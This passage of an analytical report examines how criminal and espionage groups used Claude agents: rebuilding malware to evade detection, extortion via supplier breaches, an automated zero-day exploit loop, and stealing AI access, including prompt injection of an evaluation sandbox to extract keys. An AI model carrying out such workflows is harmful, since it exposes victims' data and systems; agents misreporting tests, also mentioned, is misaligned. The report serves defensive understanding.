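The model also leaves out that detecting an implant reveals the break-in, in addition to making the tool unusable. When Olena's technicians find an implant, they can remove it, cancel her access tokens and look for other infected machines. Rebuilding the implant doesn't restore the spies' access, so they have to trick her or a colleague again.

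Rebuilding the malware also does not replace the servers it depends on. One server in Microsoft's report both directed ChocoShell and answered DNS requests in the hotel campaign. Microsoft first saw it on 27 February and the hotel campaign began in early May, so the group apparently kept it for at least two months. Blocking that server would have disrupted every version of ChocoShell that relied on it. The group had also automated how it acquired servers, so this obstacle may become easier to overcome too.

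Finally, defenders can reduce D by using AI. Martin, who thought the rebuilding loop could have a dramatic effect on cybersecurity, cites a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that frontier AI models would transform defence as well as attack within months. If defenders in the example also needed only six hours, the attacker would have a working tool half the time, which is still much better for the attacker than 18 per cent. A signature also only helps once customers' computers have received it.

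Anthropic makes a more cautious claim than the phrase "inverted the cost" suggests, writing that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders develop and deploy them. Its evidence shows that the group had built a loop in which it used Claude to modify and redeploy detected tools. Anthropic published no rebuild times or success rates, so the evidence doesn't show that the loop ran faster than the defenders did.

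### Detection by behaviour

Anthropic introduces the case as a threat only to defenders who rely on "static detections alone". Static detection examines what a file contains, while behavioural detection examines what a program does when it runs, such as reading a browser's saved passwords or setting itself to start whenever the computer restarts.

Changing a program's code is much easier than changing its behaviour. ChocoShell steals browser passwords, so every version has to get at them, and CornFlake always has to survive a restart if the spies want lasting access to Olena's laptop. An agent can rewrite all the code around these actions, but the new version will still perform them.

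Microsoft's advice on the hotel campaign relies heavily on detecting behaviour. It published a file fingerprint for each of the two programs, which helps find those copies but would miss a rebuilt one. It also listed alerts for behaviour, including programs that install themselves to run again later, tampering with Windows' security features, theft of browser passwords and unusual device code sign-ins. The sign-in alerts can catch a device code attack in which the spies use no malware.

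In the model, behavioural detection reduces D for every version after the first. Suppose an agent still rebuilds the implant in six hours, but an alert catches each new version about two and a half hours after it starts running, because it behaves like the last one. D is then about 0.1 days, and the usable share falls from 92 per cent to about 29 per cent. To bring D back to three days, the attackers have to find another way to do what triggered the alert. That may take much longer than rewriting code, and sometimes there may be no good alternative.

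Behavioural detection has weaknesses too. Legitimate programs also install themselves to run at startup, and a backup program copies files in bulk much as spyware does. Strict rules give security staff many false alarms, while loose ones let some malware through. Microsoft warns that even its alert for activity linked to a Russian state-sponsored attacker may be triggered by someone unrelated.

Anthropic found that the group also paired its password stealers with malware meant to freeze security updates on the victim's computer. Blocking new signatures could let the old version of a tool keep working there without a rebuild. Behavioural rules already on the computer could still raise an alert, and a security team that tracks updates might notice that a laptop had stopped receiving them.

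GTG-20006 had already begun to work around behavioural detection. Microsoft found that ChocoShell included a way to avoid one of Microsoft's behavioural alerts, along with measures against other kinds of scanning. Behavioural detection makes each round of rebuilding harder for the attackers, but their AI agent can still respond to any alert it can observe, whether the security product reacted to the file's contents or to its actions.

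## How did extortion groups use Claude to steal data from many companies at once?

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who stole companies' data and demanded money to keep it private. Most of their break-ins began with stolen credentials, so they had less need than the Russian-linked spies for malware that security products couldn't recognise. They used Claude to explore unfamiliar systems and copy their data. They reached the most companies by breaking into software suppliers and stealing data that belonged to the suppliers' customers.

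### ShinyHunters and pay-or-leak extortion

Anthropic suspects that the criminals are affiliates of ShinyHunters. MITRE's *ShinyHunters*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers, dates the collective's activity to 2019 or earlier. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, an October 2026 study by a security company, traces the name to Pokémon players who hunt rare "shiny" creatures. Sekoia considers ShinyHunters a brand shared by several separate groups, which would explain how it has survived arrests and the conviction of its founders.

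In traditional ransomware attacks, criminals encrypt a company's files and charge for the key, so a company with good backups can refuse to pay. In pay-or-leak extortion, they copy the data and threaten to publish or sell it, which backups can't prevent.

A company that pays also has to trust the criminals to delete its data. In spring 2026, ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, a teaching platform that universities use, and its owner, Instructure, announced a settlement in May. The terms included the return of the data and an assurance that the criminals would destroy any copies, according to Arete, a cybersecurity company, but Instructure can't verify that they destroyed every copy.

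The FBI ties ShinyHunters to over 140 break-ins and believes victims have paid the group $70 million or more, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026). These totals cover ShinyHunters as a whole, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim of GTG-50014 paid.

Anthropic concluded from the clusters' approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation, even though they used different tools. Similar approaches and objectives are fairly weak evidence on their own, because many other criminals also start with stolen credentials, look for customer data and threaten to leak it. Anthropic may have better evidence that it hasn't published. But if Sekoia is right about the shared brand, an "affiliate" may have little contact with the other clusters.

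### How the operation worked

The clusters followed roughly the same sequence, starting with a search for credentials that companies had left exposed. A French-speaking operator using the alias "frkoo" ran the largest search that Anthropic describes. Ten machines rented in Amazon's cloud downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps from several app stores, unpacked them and scanned the code for secrets such as API keys.

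Suppose Marlow Tiles, the invented importer, has an app that shows builders which tiles are in stock. The app fetches the stock list from Marlow's cloud storage, so its developer wrote the storage key into the code. Anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and read the key. If the key opens the whole storage account, it also gives access to the customer list.

Each of frkoo's machines had about 180,000 apps to process. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took, but if each app took ten seconds, the machines would have finished in about three weeks. The search didn't require AI, because frkoo used an existing scanner that finds secrets in code. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the pipeline Claude built or ran.

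The same operator also collected email addresses from organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. These addresses contributed to a second supply of stolen credentials, tokens that let the holder act as a particular programmer on GitHub. In most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo, the attackers got in through the apps or GitHub. Across the clusters, the criminals searched many other public sources, and they phoned and emailed employees to trick them into giving access.

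The criminals then tested each key before using it, because many exposed keys have expired or open nothing of value. They also graded some for resale. frkoo's pipeline immediately posted each secret it confirmed as working to a group on the messaging app Telegram, which sorted the finds into more than 100 types of source.

A single key rarely gives access to everything, so the criminals used the first one to look for others. They copied stores of passwords and tokens and abused the automated systems that build and install a company's software. These systems often hold powerful keys because they need permission to change the software that customers use.

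The criminals took the data out through six kinds of channel, including consumer cloud storage, Telegram and ordinary bulk requests to the victim's systems. Employees also send files to consumer storage services, so the destination alone may not alert a security team. The criminals then stored the data on their own servers, sorted by victim, along with keys that still worked.

They also tried to keep their access by creating new keys and sign-in sessions in the victims' accounts. A company that discovers a stolen key will normally cancel and replace it, but that doesn't affect any new keys the intruder has created, just as resetting Olena's password wouldn't remove a device that the Russian-linked spies had registered.

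The clusters made money from extortion, but also by reselling credentials and stealing money directly. Some used victims' AI keys to run further attacks at the victims' expense. frkoo had a shop for stolen payment cards, with an interactive map of the cardholders' addresses. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police, which Anthropic thinks was branding and not a trick to catch victims.

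One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The payments supposedly came through HackerOne, a service companies use to reward people who report security flaws. Attackers also appeared to read other people's reports on such services to learn about their targets.

### Why one supplier exposes many customers

In a supply-chain compromise, attackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. Suppose Marlow Tiles does its accounts on a software company's website. The software company stores Marlow's invoices on its servers alongside those of several hundred other firms. It also holds a token for Dana's email so that it can send invoices in her name.

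Even if Marlow trains Dana to recognise phishing and keeps every laptop up to date, an intruder in the software company's systems can copy Marlow's invoices without entering Marlow's network. With Dana's token, the intruder can also read her mail, and so move from the supplier into Marlow's own accounts.

This gives extortionists more leverage. Anthropic describes criminals threatening to leak both a supplier's own data and its customers' data, so the supplier risks losing its customers' trust along with its secrets.

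#### About 200 customer organisations

One affiliate appeared to specialise in this kind of attack. It broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customer organisations.

The affiliate then copied an application's session store, which holds records of signed-in users. This one contained more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft work accounts from more than 40 corporate tenants. An application can hold tokens from many companies if their employees sign in to it with their work accounts.

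Anthropic says that this took about 34 hours and that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". That averages roughly 62 token sets and slightly more than one tenant an hour. But the average is a poor measure of how fast the agents worked, because copying one database can yield thousands of token sets at once. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the tokens still worked or how many of the 40 tenants the affiliate later entered.

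#### Thousands of customer organisations

The other supplier breach began with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page. When someone else opens the page, the code runs in their browser and can act with their permissions. The attacker used the flaw to get into a software provider, gained wider permissions and took data from thousands of its customer organisations.

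Anthropic reports that Claude helped the attacker understand the programming interfaces through which other software requests data from the provider, create tokens with high privileges, and build tools that exported data in bulk from one customer after another. A thief without AI would have had to study the provider's product and write export tools that might be useless against any other company.

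#### How much of the scale came from AI?

When attackers steal data through a supplier, the number of companies they can reach depends largely on the supplier's customer list, whether a person or an AI model copies the data. The number of customers affected therefore isn't good evidence of what AI contributed. In 2025, before the period that Anthropic's report covers, ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 760 companies with tokens stolen from a product of the sales software company Salesloft, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025).

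The harm also varies widely between customers. Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, found that the Canvas breach affected more than 150 British higher education institutions, apparently without doing much damage. Anthropic's figures of 200 and "thousands" are counts of organisations whose data the attackers took, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the loss affected each one.

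### From one token to a whole cloud in three hours

AI's effect is more likely to show in the attackers' speed. In one case, they went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours, then copied the contents of its internal data stores. At an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

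If the attackers first use the token at one in the morning, they control the cloud three hours later, and a security team that reviews its alerts at nine may find that the data has already been stolen. To respond in time, the team would need someone on duty at night or an automated system with permission to cut off a suspicious account.

The figures show only that AI-assisted attackers can move this fast. Anthropic doesn't report how long similar break-ins took the same criminals without Claude. A skilled intruder with a token that grants useful access might also need only an afternoon, and some developers' permissions are so broad that an intruder using their token would need little further access. Anthropic calls the attackers' pace relatively consistent, but it gives times for only a few of their intrusions.

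### Vibe hacking

Anthropic compares much of the clusters' work to "vibe hacking", in which an attacker gives an AI agent a general goal and lets it work out the details. The phrase echoes "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. Anthropic (2025) reported on an earlier criminal operation of this kind in August 2025.

Suppose a criminal has a working key to Marlow's systems and asks an agent for the customer data. The agent searches the systems and finds an old stock control program, written by an employee who left years ago. It works out that the customers' details are in a table with an unhelpful name, then writes and runs a script to copy them. If the script fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. It then gives the criminal a summary of what it found.

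According to Anthropic, GTG-50014's operators very often left it to the AI to work through an unfamiliar environment and find the valuable data, so they may never have learned how the software there worked.

This matters more when an attacker has credentials for many companies. A pipeline like frkoo's might produce working credentials for hundreds, each with its own mix of databases, cloud services and in-house software. A person working alone would have to ignore most of these companies or spend days learning each system. Agents can explore many systems at once, so the attacker's time and knowledge limit the number of victims much less than before.

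Anthropic concludes that "security through obscurity", the hope that attackers won't find or understand an unusual system, is no longer viable. The cases give good reason not to rely on obscurity, but they don't show that it has no effect. An agent still needs time to understand an unfamiliar system, and each mistake gives defenders another chance to notice it. Anthropic describes successful thefts in detail but doesn't say how often agents failed to understand a system.

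Leaving the work to an agent may have drawbacks for the criminal too, because an operator who doesn't follow what the agent is doing could easily miss careless mistakes. frkoo exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and the passwords to some tools, and posted material on a public website directly from inside a victim's environment. But criminals made such mistakes before they had AI, and Anthropic doesn't say whether frkoo or Claude made these.

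### What Anthropic reported and what the criminals claimed

Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened victim is more likely to pay. Sekoia found that ShinyHunters has repeatedly publicised higher breach figures than its victims later confirmed. Anthropic could see more than most outsiders because some of the work passed through Claude. It presents most of the thefts as established, but attributes a few claims only to the criminals.

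| Victim | What Anthropic reports as fact | What remains a claim or unclear |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Technology provider | Attackers took more than a terabyte, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records | Whether the company paid |
| Airline | Attackers got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | How many records they copied |
| Energy company | Attackers compromised the company | Their claim that they could control car chargers in customers' homes |
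| First software supplier | Attackers took data belonging to about 200 customer organisations | How many of those customers they then attacked directly |
| Second software supplier | Attackers took data from thousands of customer organisations | How much they took from each |

The theft from the technology provider was among the most serious. National identifiers are hard to replace, so the people affected may still be at risk of fraud long after they get new payment cards. The attackers posted the stolen data on a public website to pressure the company to pay. This made their threat more credible, but it also meant that others might copy the data before the company decided what to do.

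The operators' most alarming claim, if true, was that they could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in the homes of the energy company's customers. That control would let them stop cars from charging overnight, or perhaps disturb the local electricity supply by switching many chargers at once. Anthropic repeats the claim without confirming it, and doesn't report that the operators ever changed the current in anyone's charger.

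### Victims and arrests

Anthropic doesn't name the companies in the case, although it says it worked with victims to deal with the threat. A company's own breach notice probably won't show whether it was part of this case, because such notices are meant to inform customers about what data they have lost, and the company may not know which AI model, if any, the thieves used.

Matching Anthropic's descriptions to known breaches is risky, because ShinyHunters has had so many victims that some will look similar by chance. The Canvas intruders, for example, also used cross-site scripting against a supplier with many customers. But cross-site scripting is a very common flaw in web applications, and no public evidence establishes that Canvas was the supplier in Anthropic's case.

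The arrests of autumn 2026 don't provide a link either. The Hacker News' *FBI Arrests Another ShinyHunters Suspect Reportedly Involved in Its Jobs Portal Hack* (2026) lists three:

- Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam on 15 September.
- Jordanian authorities detained a suspect on 29 September, according to unnamed sources.
- The FBI announced another arrest on 9 October, reportedly of a Canadian citizen in Pennsylvania.

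The first arrest came five days after Anthropic published its report, and by then the company had shared information with authorities. That information may have helped, but The Hacker News doesn't connect any of the three suspects with GTG-50014 or Claude. Much of the coverage concerns a break-in at the FBI's jobs website, which ShinyHunters announced on 22 September, after the period Anthropic's report covers.

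Other accounts of the group also leave AI's role unclear. Krebs (2026), in *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests*, reports that the group was extorting Jeppesen ForeFlight, an aviation business that Boeing had sold, when the Jordanian authorities detained their suspect. Waqas (2026), in *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims*, describes suspicions that an American negotiator helped run a website used to pressure nearly 100 organisations. If investigators are right, ShinyHunters still relied on an experienced person for part of the extortion, regardless of how much of the theft it could hand to AI.

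## How did a Chinese-speaking group automate the search for software flaws?

GTG-10007 had AI agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock and kept the exploits that worked. An exploit for the right flaw can get an attacker in without the stolen credentials that the extortion groups relied on, but finding such a flaw is slow, specialised work. Anthropic says two things used to limit cyber operations, the supply of working exploits and the supply of people able to use them. It calls an automated system for producing exploits an "exploit foundry", and says several threat actors have set one up with AI.

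### The operators

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking people who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a Hunan university. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't report that either company knew about the operation.

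Otto says the two undergraduates ran the foundry. Anthropic describes a team with "multiple operators" and doesn't say which of them did the vulnerability research. The students' involvement is some evidence that this work takes less experience than it used to, although one of them was nearly a professional.

None of this establishes that the Chinese state directed the group. Anthropic says the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name an agency, a contract or anyone who gave orders. It uses the term "state-nexus" for the Russian-linked GTG-20006 but not for GTG-10007. Anthropic was more definite in November 2025, when its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the activity of another group, GTG-1002, to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company identifies who is behind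 an operation "where the evidence allows", so it may have lacked proof in the Changsha case.

The operators could have been working for a government, for a company that sells to one, or for themselves. Their interest in foreign military documents probably fits a government client best, since few others would pay for them, but Anthropic does not report any client.

### The research loop

The group's main research target was a major endpoint-security product, software that runs on an organisation's computers to detect intrusions. It also studied network and security appliances such as firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

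Such products attract attackers. Marlow Tiles' firewall has to handle traffic from the internet, so an attacker may be able to reach it without sending Dana a fake invoice. An intruder who controls the security software on her computer might be able to switch off the alarm. One flaw in such a product can also expose every customer that runs the same version.

Manufacturers usually keep the source code of these products secret. The group's agents therefore worked from compiled programs and firmware, the software built into a device. As Anthropic describes it, the loop had five steps:

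1. The group obtained a manufacturer's firmware and used a custom skill to decrypt it.
2. An agent examined the code with a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something a programmer can read. It made thousands of requests to the decompiler as it traced how the parts of the program connect.
3. The agent proposed where a flaw might lie, drawing on a knowledge base that the group had built up and on earlier demonstrations of similar flaws.
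4. It wrote an exploit for the suspected flaw and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's lab.
5. If the exploit failed, the agent revised it and tried again. If it worked, the group added it to a private collection.

For example, an agent might notice that a firewall's sign-in page reserves space for a 64-character username but never checks the length. The agent enters a longer username on the lab copy. If nothing happens, the idea was wrong or incomplete. If the device crashes, the agent can investigate the flaw further.

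Testing on the lab copy gives the agent a result that doesn't depend on its own opinion of the code. The group also had agents examine different components in parallel and told them to require evidence. Agents can still misreport a test, as the Sophos case suggests.

Defenders use similar loops. Anthropic gave Claude a virtual machine with analysis tools and the latest versions of open-source projects. The company reports finding and validating more than 500 high-severity flaws this way. That makes GTG-10007's results plausible, although published source code is easier to read than decompiled firmware.

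Other attackers have also tried to make models better at this research. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who experimented with a Claude Code skill containing more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The cases steer the model towards the kinds of mistake an experienced researcher would look for. GTG-10007's knowledge base may have served the same purpose.

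### How many zero-days did the group find?

One workflow that ran continuously on network appliances produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month". A possible zero-day is only an agent's report of a flaw, which may turn out to be a harmless bug, lie in code that no attacker can reach, or be real but already known to the manufacturer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's disclosures that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

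The share of AI findings that reviewers judge to be real has varied widely between projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and its partners search important software for flaws with Mythos Preview, a more capable model than those GTG-10007 used. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and judged about nine in ten to be real. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. His post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that the same model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, of which the project's security team accepted one. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another post on his blog, describes an AI scan in which the maintainers accepted five of 45 findings and considered most of the others just bugs.

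The table applies each of these rates to an illustrative dozen findings.

| Review | Findings checked | Real vulnerabilities | Real ones in a dozen at the same rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Project Glasswing, open-source findings rated high or critical | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) | About 11 |
| curl, Mythos Preview scan | 5 | 1 (20%) | About 2 |
| curl, OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 (11%) | About 1 |

None of these rates applies directly to GTG-10007. Researchers have examined curl so thoroughly that few easy flaws remain, while outsiders may have examined an appliance's firmware much less. The group's lab tests should also have removed many false findings, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dozen had passed those tests. The Glasswing rate may also be too generous. Garrity questioned it after noticing that Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202).

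Claimed totals can also far exceed confirmed ones. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports that the company 360 claimed its AI model had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. Some of the others may be real flaws that nobody has checked yet.

A real flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. For some of the findings, Garrity could compare Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

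#### From the lab to a real target

The evidence is stronger for the endpoint-security product, in which the group found multiple previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) and validated them in its own lab. The same research produced working exploits for several families of appliances, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of these exploits relied on zero-days.

An exploit that works in the lab may fail on a target's system, because the group chose the version and settings of the copy it tested. A ministry's firewall might run newer firmware or have the vulnerable feature switched off.

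In a separate workflow, the group tried to exploit the same appliances at several government organisations around the world. Anthropic doesn't report whether these attempts succeeded or used the new flaws, and it doesn't connect any of the group's confirmed data thefts to a zero-day. It says some hands-on intrusions followed from the automated exploitation, while in others the group got in through weak or stolen credentials and exposed management consoles.

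Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI. They planned to attack many targets, but Google may have stopped them before they began. The exploit bypassed the second sign-in check in a popular administration tool, but attackers still needed a valid username and password.

Attackers can also do serious damage without zero-days. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI framework that, without human input, exploited flaws for which software makers had already issued fixes. Such attacks work against any organisation that hasn't installed the fixes. GTG-10007 also checked the systems it found against lists of known vulnerabilities.

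False findings cause less trouble for attackers than for defenders. Anthropic found that the time people needed to check, report and fix flaws limited its Glasswing work. By late May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. GTG-10007 didn't need to report or fix anything, and could discard whatever failed in the lab. Even one reliable zero-day in a popular firewall could give it access to many networks, so the lowest rate in the table would still be worrying. Anthropic doesn't name the products the group studied or say whether their makers have fixed the flaws.

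### Agent swarms and campaign memory

While it researched vulnerabilities, the group also developed malware, scouted foreign governments' networks and collected public documents in bulk. It shared tools and servers across these projects.

For reconnaissance, agents repeatedly searched for systems exposed to the internet, identified the products running on them and looked for ways in. Each round produced new targets for the next. The searches covered government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and more than a dozen Chinese companies.

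The operators often used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided a job among many subagents. If a ministry had 60 systems on the internet, for instance, the lead agent could assign six to each of ten subagents and combine their results. The operators used swarms to scout targets and to continue working inside a network after a break-in.

The group also kept what Anthropic calls campaign memory. An agent doesn't automatically know what happened in earlier sessions, so the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions for the agents to read. A new session could then continue the campaign without an operator explaining it again.

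Campaign memory has drawbacks for attackers. If an agent records a false finding, later sessions may build on it. Whenever a Claude agent read the notes, it could also have exposed a summary of the campaign to Anthropic's investigators.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a similar approach by a suspected China-linked actor, which combined a memory system with multi-agent testing tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google doesn't link that actor to GTG-10007.

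Thirteen other agents collected material on a schedule, with no person involved. They downloaded public information, including US military and government web pages, contract postings and social media content, and got around websites' defences against bots. Another process summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent digests to a distribution portal. The portal suggests the group expected other people to read the digests, but Anthropic doesn't say who.

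### The victims, and a contradiction about where they were

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies and companies in education, retail, energy, health care and finance. As with the Russian-linked group's list, many of these were targets and not confirmed victims. Anthropic gives details of three cases in which the group reached data or internal systems:

- It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company's cloud storage.
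- It got into a retailer's production systems, the ones that run the live business, and showed that it could change them.
- It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The last case and the attempts to exploit government appliances around the world are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the group "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims".

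Anthropic may mean that people took part only in the Chinese intrusions, while agents attacked foreign organisations automatically. It contrasts the hands-on work with global targeting "in AI workflows". If so, agents could have retrieved the citizen records without an operator steering them, perhaps from a poorly protected online service. But Anthropic says an AI assistant also explored networks, collected credentials and copied data in the hands-on intrusions, so it isn't clear what Anthropic counts as hands-on. The statement may also be too broad.

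If it is accurate, the retailer was probably Chinese, and the education company may have been too. That would complicate the description of the group as spies, because it would be odd for someone gathering foreign intelligence for China to steal from Chinese companies. A security service might want data on its own citizens, though, and the operators might also have been practising on nearby targets or hoping to make money. The citizen records are the only stolen data that Anthropic places outside China, and it doesn't say how many the group took.

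## Why did attackers steal access to AI models?

Agents that work around the clock, like those of the Changsha group, run up large bills for AI use. They also work through an account that the AI company can investigate and ban. Criminals who steal another customer's access avoid the bill, and the records show that customer's name instead of theirs. Anthropic says that AI access is increasingly the only thing some criminal groups are after.

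Anthropic charges for the text that Claude reads and writes, so a thief who uses Marlow Tiles' API key heavily can leave the firm with a large bill. Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking, because AI models like Claude are large language models (LLMs). Thieves also steal session tokens, the access tokens that keep a browser signed in to a website.

### Loot, compute and cover

Anthropic lists three things that a stolen key gives an attacker: loot, compute and cover.

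Attackers can make money from a stolen key by reselling the access. They pay nothing for it, so almost any price is profit. If a thief resells $10,000 worth of AI use at 80 per cent off, the thief takes in $2,000 and the key's owner owes the full $10,000. GTG-50021, the fake reseller described below, made money by selling stolen Claude accounts to other resellers.

Stolen access gave attackers compute, meaning AI work that someone else paid for. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to running their own attacks with those keys. They used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service for blockchain applications and continued attacking a non-profit they had already breached. frkoo also kept building the stolen-card shop during those weeks. Anthropic says the criminals took victims'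 AI keys from the victims' software suppliers.

A stolen key also helped hide the attackers, because their activity appeared under the owner's name. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, written for the sign-in company Okta, Kirk (2026) warns that attacks run on stolen AI access are far harder for investigators to trace to their source. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month, mixed malicious requests with the owners' ordinary ones.

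Stolen access is harder to notice when its owner already uses a lot of AI. In March 2026, an attacker stole a key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had put a dashboard for running agents on the internet, and a bug switched off the sign-in check. The attacker found the dashboard, asked an agent for its key and used about $600,000 worth of AI over three weeks. METR often runs very large tests and was used to strange error messages, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. The AI developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone. METR doesn't say what the attacker used the models for.

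### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms for money. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums.

The group also had experience getting past identity checks. Its bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed the checks and saved the accounts for later. The group ran copies of verification pages that relayed everything to the real service, so victims completed a genuine identity check while the group kept their documents and signed-in sessions.

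The group's first reported target in the AI industry was a vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The group used prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an AI system would read so that the system would follow them. This gave the group the credentials stored in the sandbox, including the vendor's production keys for models from several AI companies. Isolating a sandbox does little to protect other systems if the keys to those systems are stored inside it.

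The group's tools automatically switched to the stolen keys, so the vendor began paying for attacks on itself and for simultaneous attacks on unrelated targets.

The group next used the same servers to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It repeated a method that had already worked, with small changes for each company. The operator kept a file for each target that launched agents to scout and attack it in parallel, and the group retested any access the agents reported. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty companies the group got into.

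#### The search for an unreleased Claude

The group's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen methods, and all failed.

An ordinary stolen key would not have been enough to reach restricted models, because a key gives access only to the models its owner may use. METR keeps its keys for public models separate from those for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. An outside evaluator may hold these more sensitive keys, which makes it an obvious target. Anthropic reports that some groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programmes that give trusted users early or wider access.

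Anthropic doesn't explain why GTG-50020 wanted the model. The model might have been better at finding software flaws than any model for sale, or it might have had weaker safeguards. The group had tried to get millions of dollars for hotel or financial data, so it may also have expected to sell the access.

METR had a second incident in May 2026 that looks similar. Someone warned the organisation that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to the most advanced AI models. The hackers used AI agents heavily to look for security flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

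These hackers could have been GTG-50020, since their motive, heavy use of agents and apparent goal all match that group's. But neither METR nor Anthropic links them, and Anthropic describes more than one group with the same goal. The incident is therefore better evidence that criminals wanted this kind of access than of these hackers' identity.

### GTG-50021: the shop that sold fake Claude

GTG-50021 ran a shop that offered cheap access to Claude and supplied a different model. Its members speak Russian and Ukrainian, and one used the alias "kl1zy". Suppose that Tom, an invented freelance programmer who already has a Claude account, wants to pay less:

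1. Tom buys the discounted access and installs the shop's software.
2. He asks for help with some code, and the shop quietly sends his question to another company's model.
3. The answer comes back as if Claude had written it.
4. Meanwhile, the software steals the credentials for Tom's real Claude account.
5. The group sells them to other resellers, whose customers can then use Claude at Tom's expense.

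Tom might not notice the substitution for some time, because many models can handle routine programming. The group earned money from him twice, first as a customer and then as stock it sold to its competitors.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme that used fake versions of popular coding tools, including Claude Code. They contained malware that stole every credential on the victim's device and kept watching for new sign-ins. If a victim noticed the theft and reset the account, the malware would steal the new session the next time they signed in.

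Sources outside Anthropic have described similar tricks. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes attackers, whom Google calls UNC6993, who ran a fake portal for joining a group of AI users. They used the portal to send people to the real AI service and persuade them to copy their sign-in data back to the attackers. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that people who buy from unofficial resellers may get an inferior model and have their conversations searched for sensitive information.

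Nobody has published how many people bought from GTG-50021 or how many accounts it sold. Unlike in the other five cases, Anthropic doesn't describe the group using Claude to attack anyone. The group mainly used Claude as a lure and sold stolen access to it.

### The market for keys and cheap access

Many resellers deliver the model they advertise. Unit 42 calls them transfer stations. A customer buys credit from the station and sends it a question. The station forwards the question to the AI company using one of its many keys, then returns the answer. Many customers are ordinary programmers looking for a bargain. Others live where the AI companies don't offer their services, and many of the advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao.

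Some resellers get cheap access by exploiting free credits instead of stealing it. This cheats the companies that give the credits, but it doesn't leave another customer with a bill. Kirk investigated a reseller called Poison Claude, which collected the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud service gives away and used them to buy real Claude access. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Other resellers use bots to open accounts in bulk and claim free trials or credits meant for start-ups. Over one month, Kirk's team counted more than 105,000 attempts to sign up to a single AI video company from 251 internet addresses.

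Some stolen keys were left exposed in apps and public code, as frkoo's search of Android apps showed. Others come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer.

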